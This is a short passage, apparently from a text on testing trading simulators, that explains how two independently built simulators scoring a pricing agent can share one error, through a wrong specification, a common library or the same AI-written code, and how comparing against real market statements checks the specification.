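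For the pricing agent, the second simulator exposed the fee error only because the specification was correct and the second team followed it. If the specification had given the wrong order, both simulators would have scored the episode at 61. The same could happen if both teams used the same accounting library that cancels trades before charging fees, or if both asked an AI assistant to write the settlement code and it made the same mistake twice.

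The firm could plant errors in the developer's simulator to see whether the comparison catches them, but this would not measure shared errors, because the planted ones exist in only one version. It could have the teams use different libraries and assistants, which should remove some of the shared errors. To check the specification itself, the firm needs results that were not derived from the specification. It could run real trades through both simulators and compare the balances with the market's account statements.
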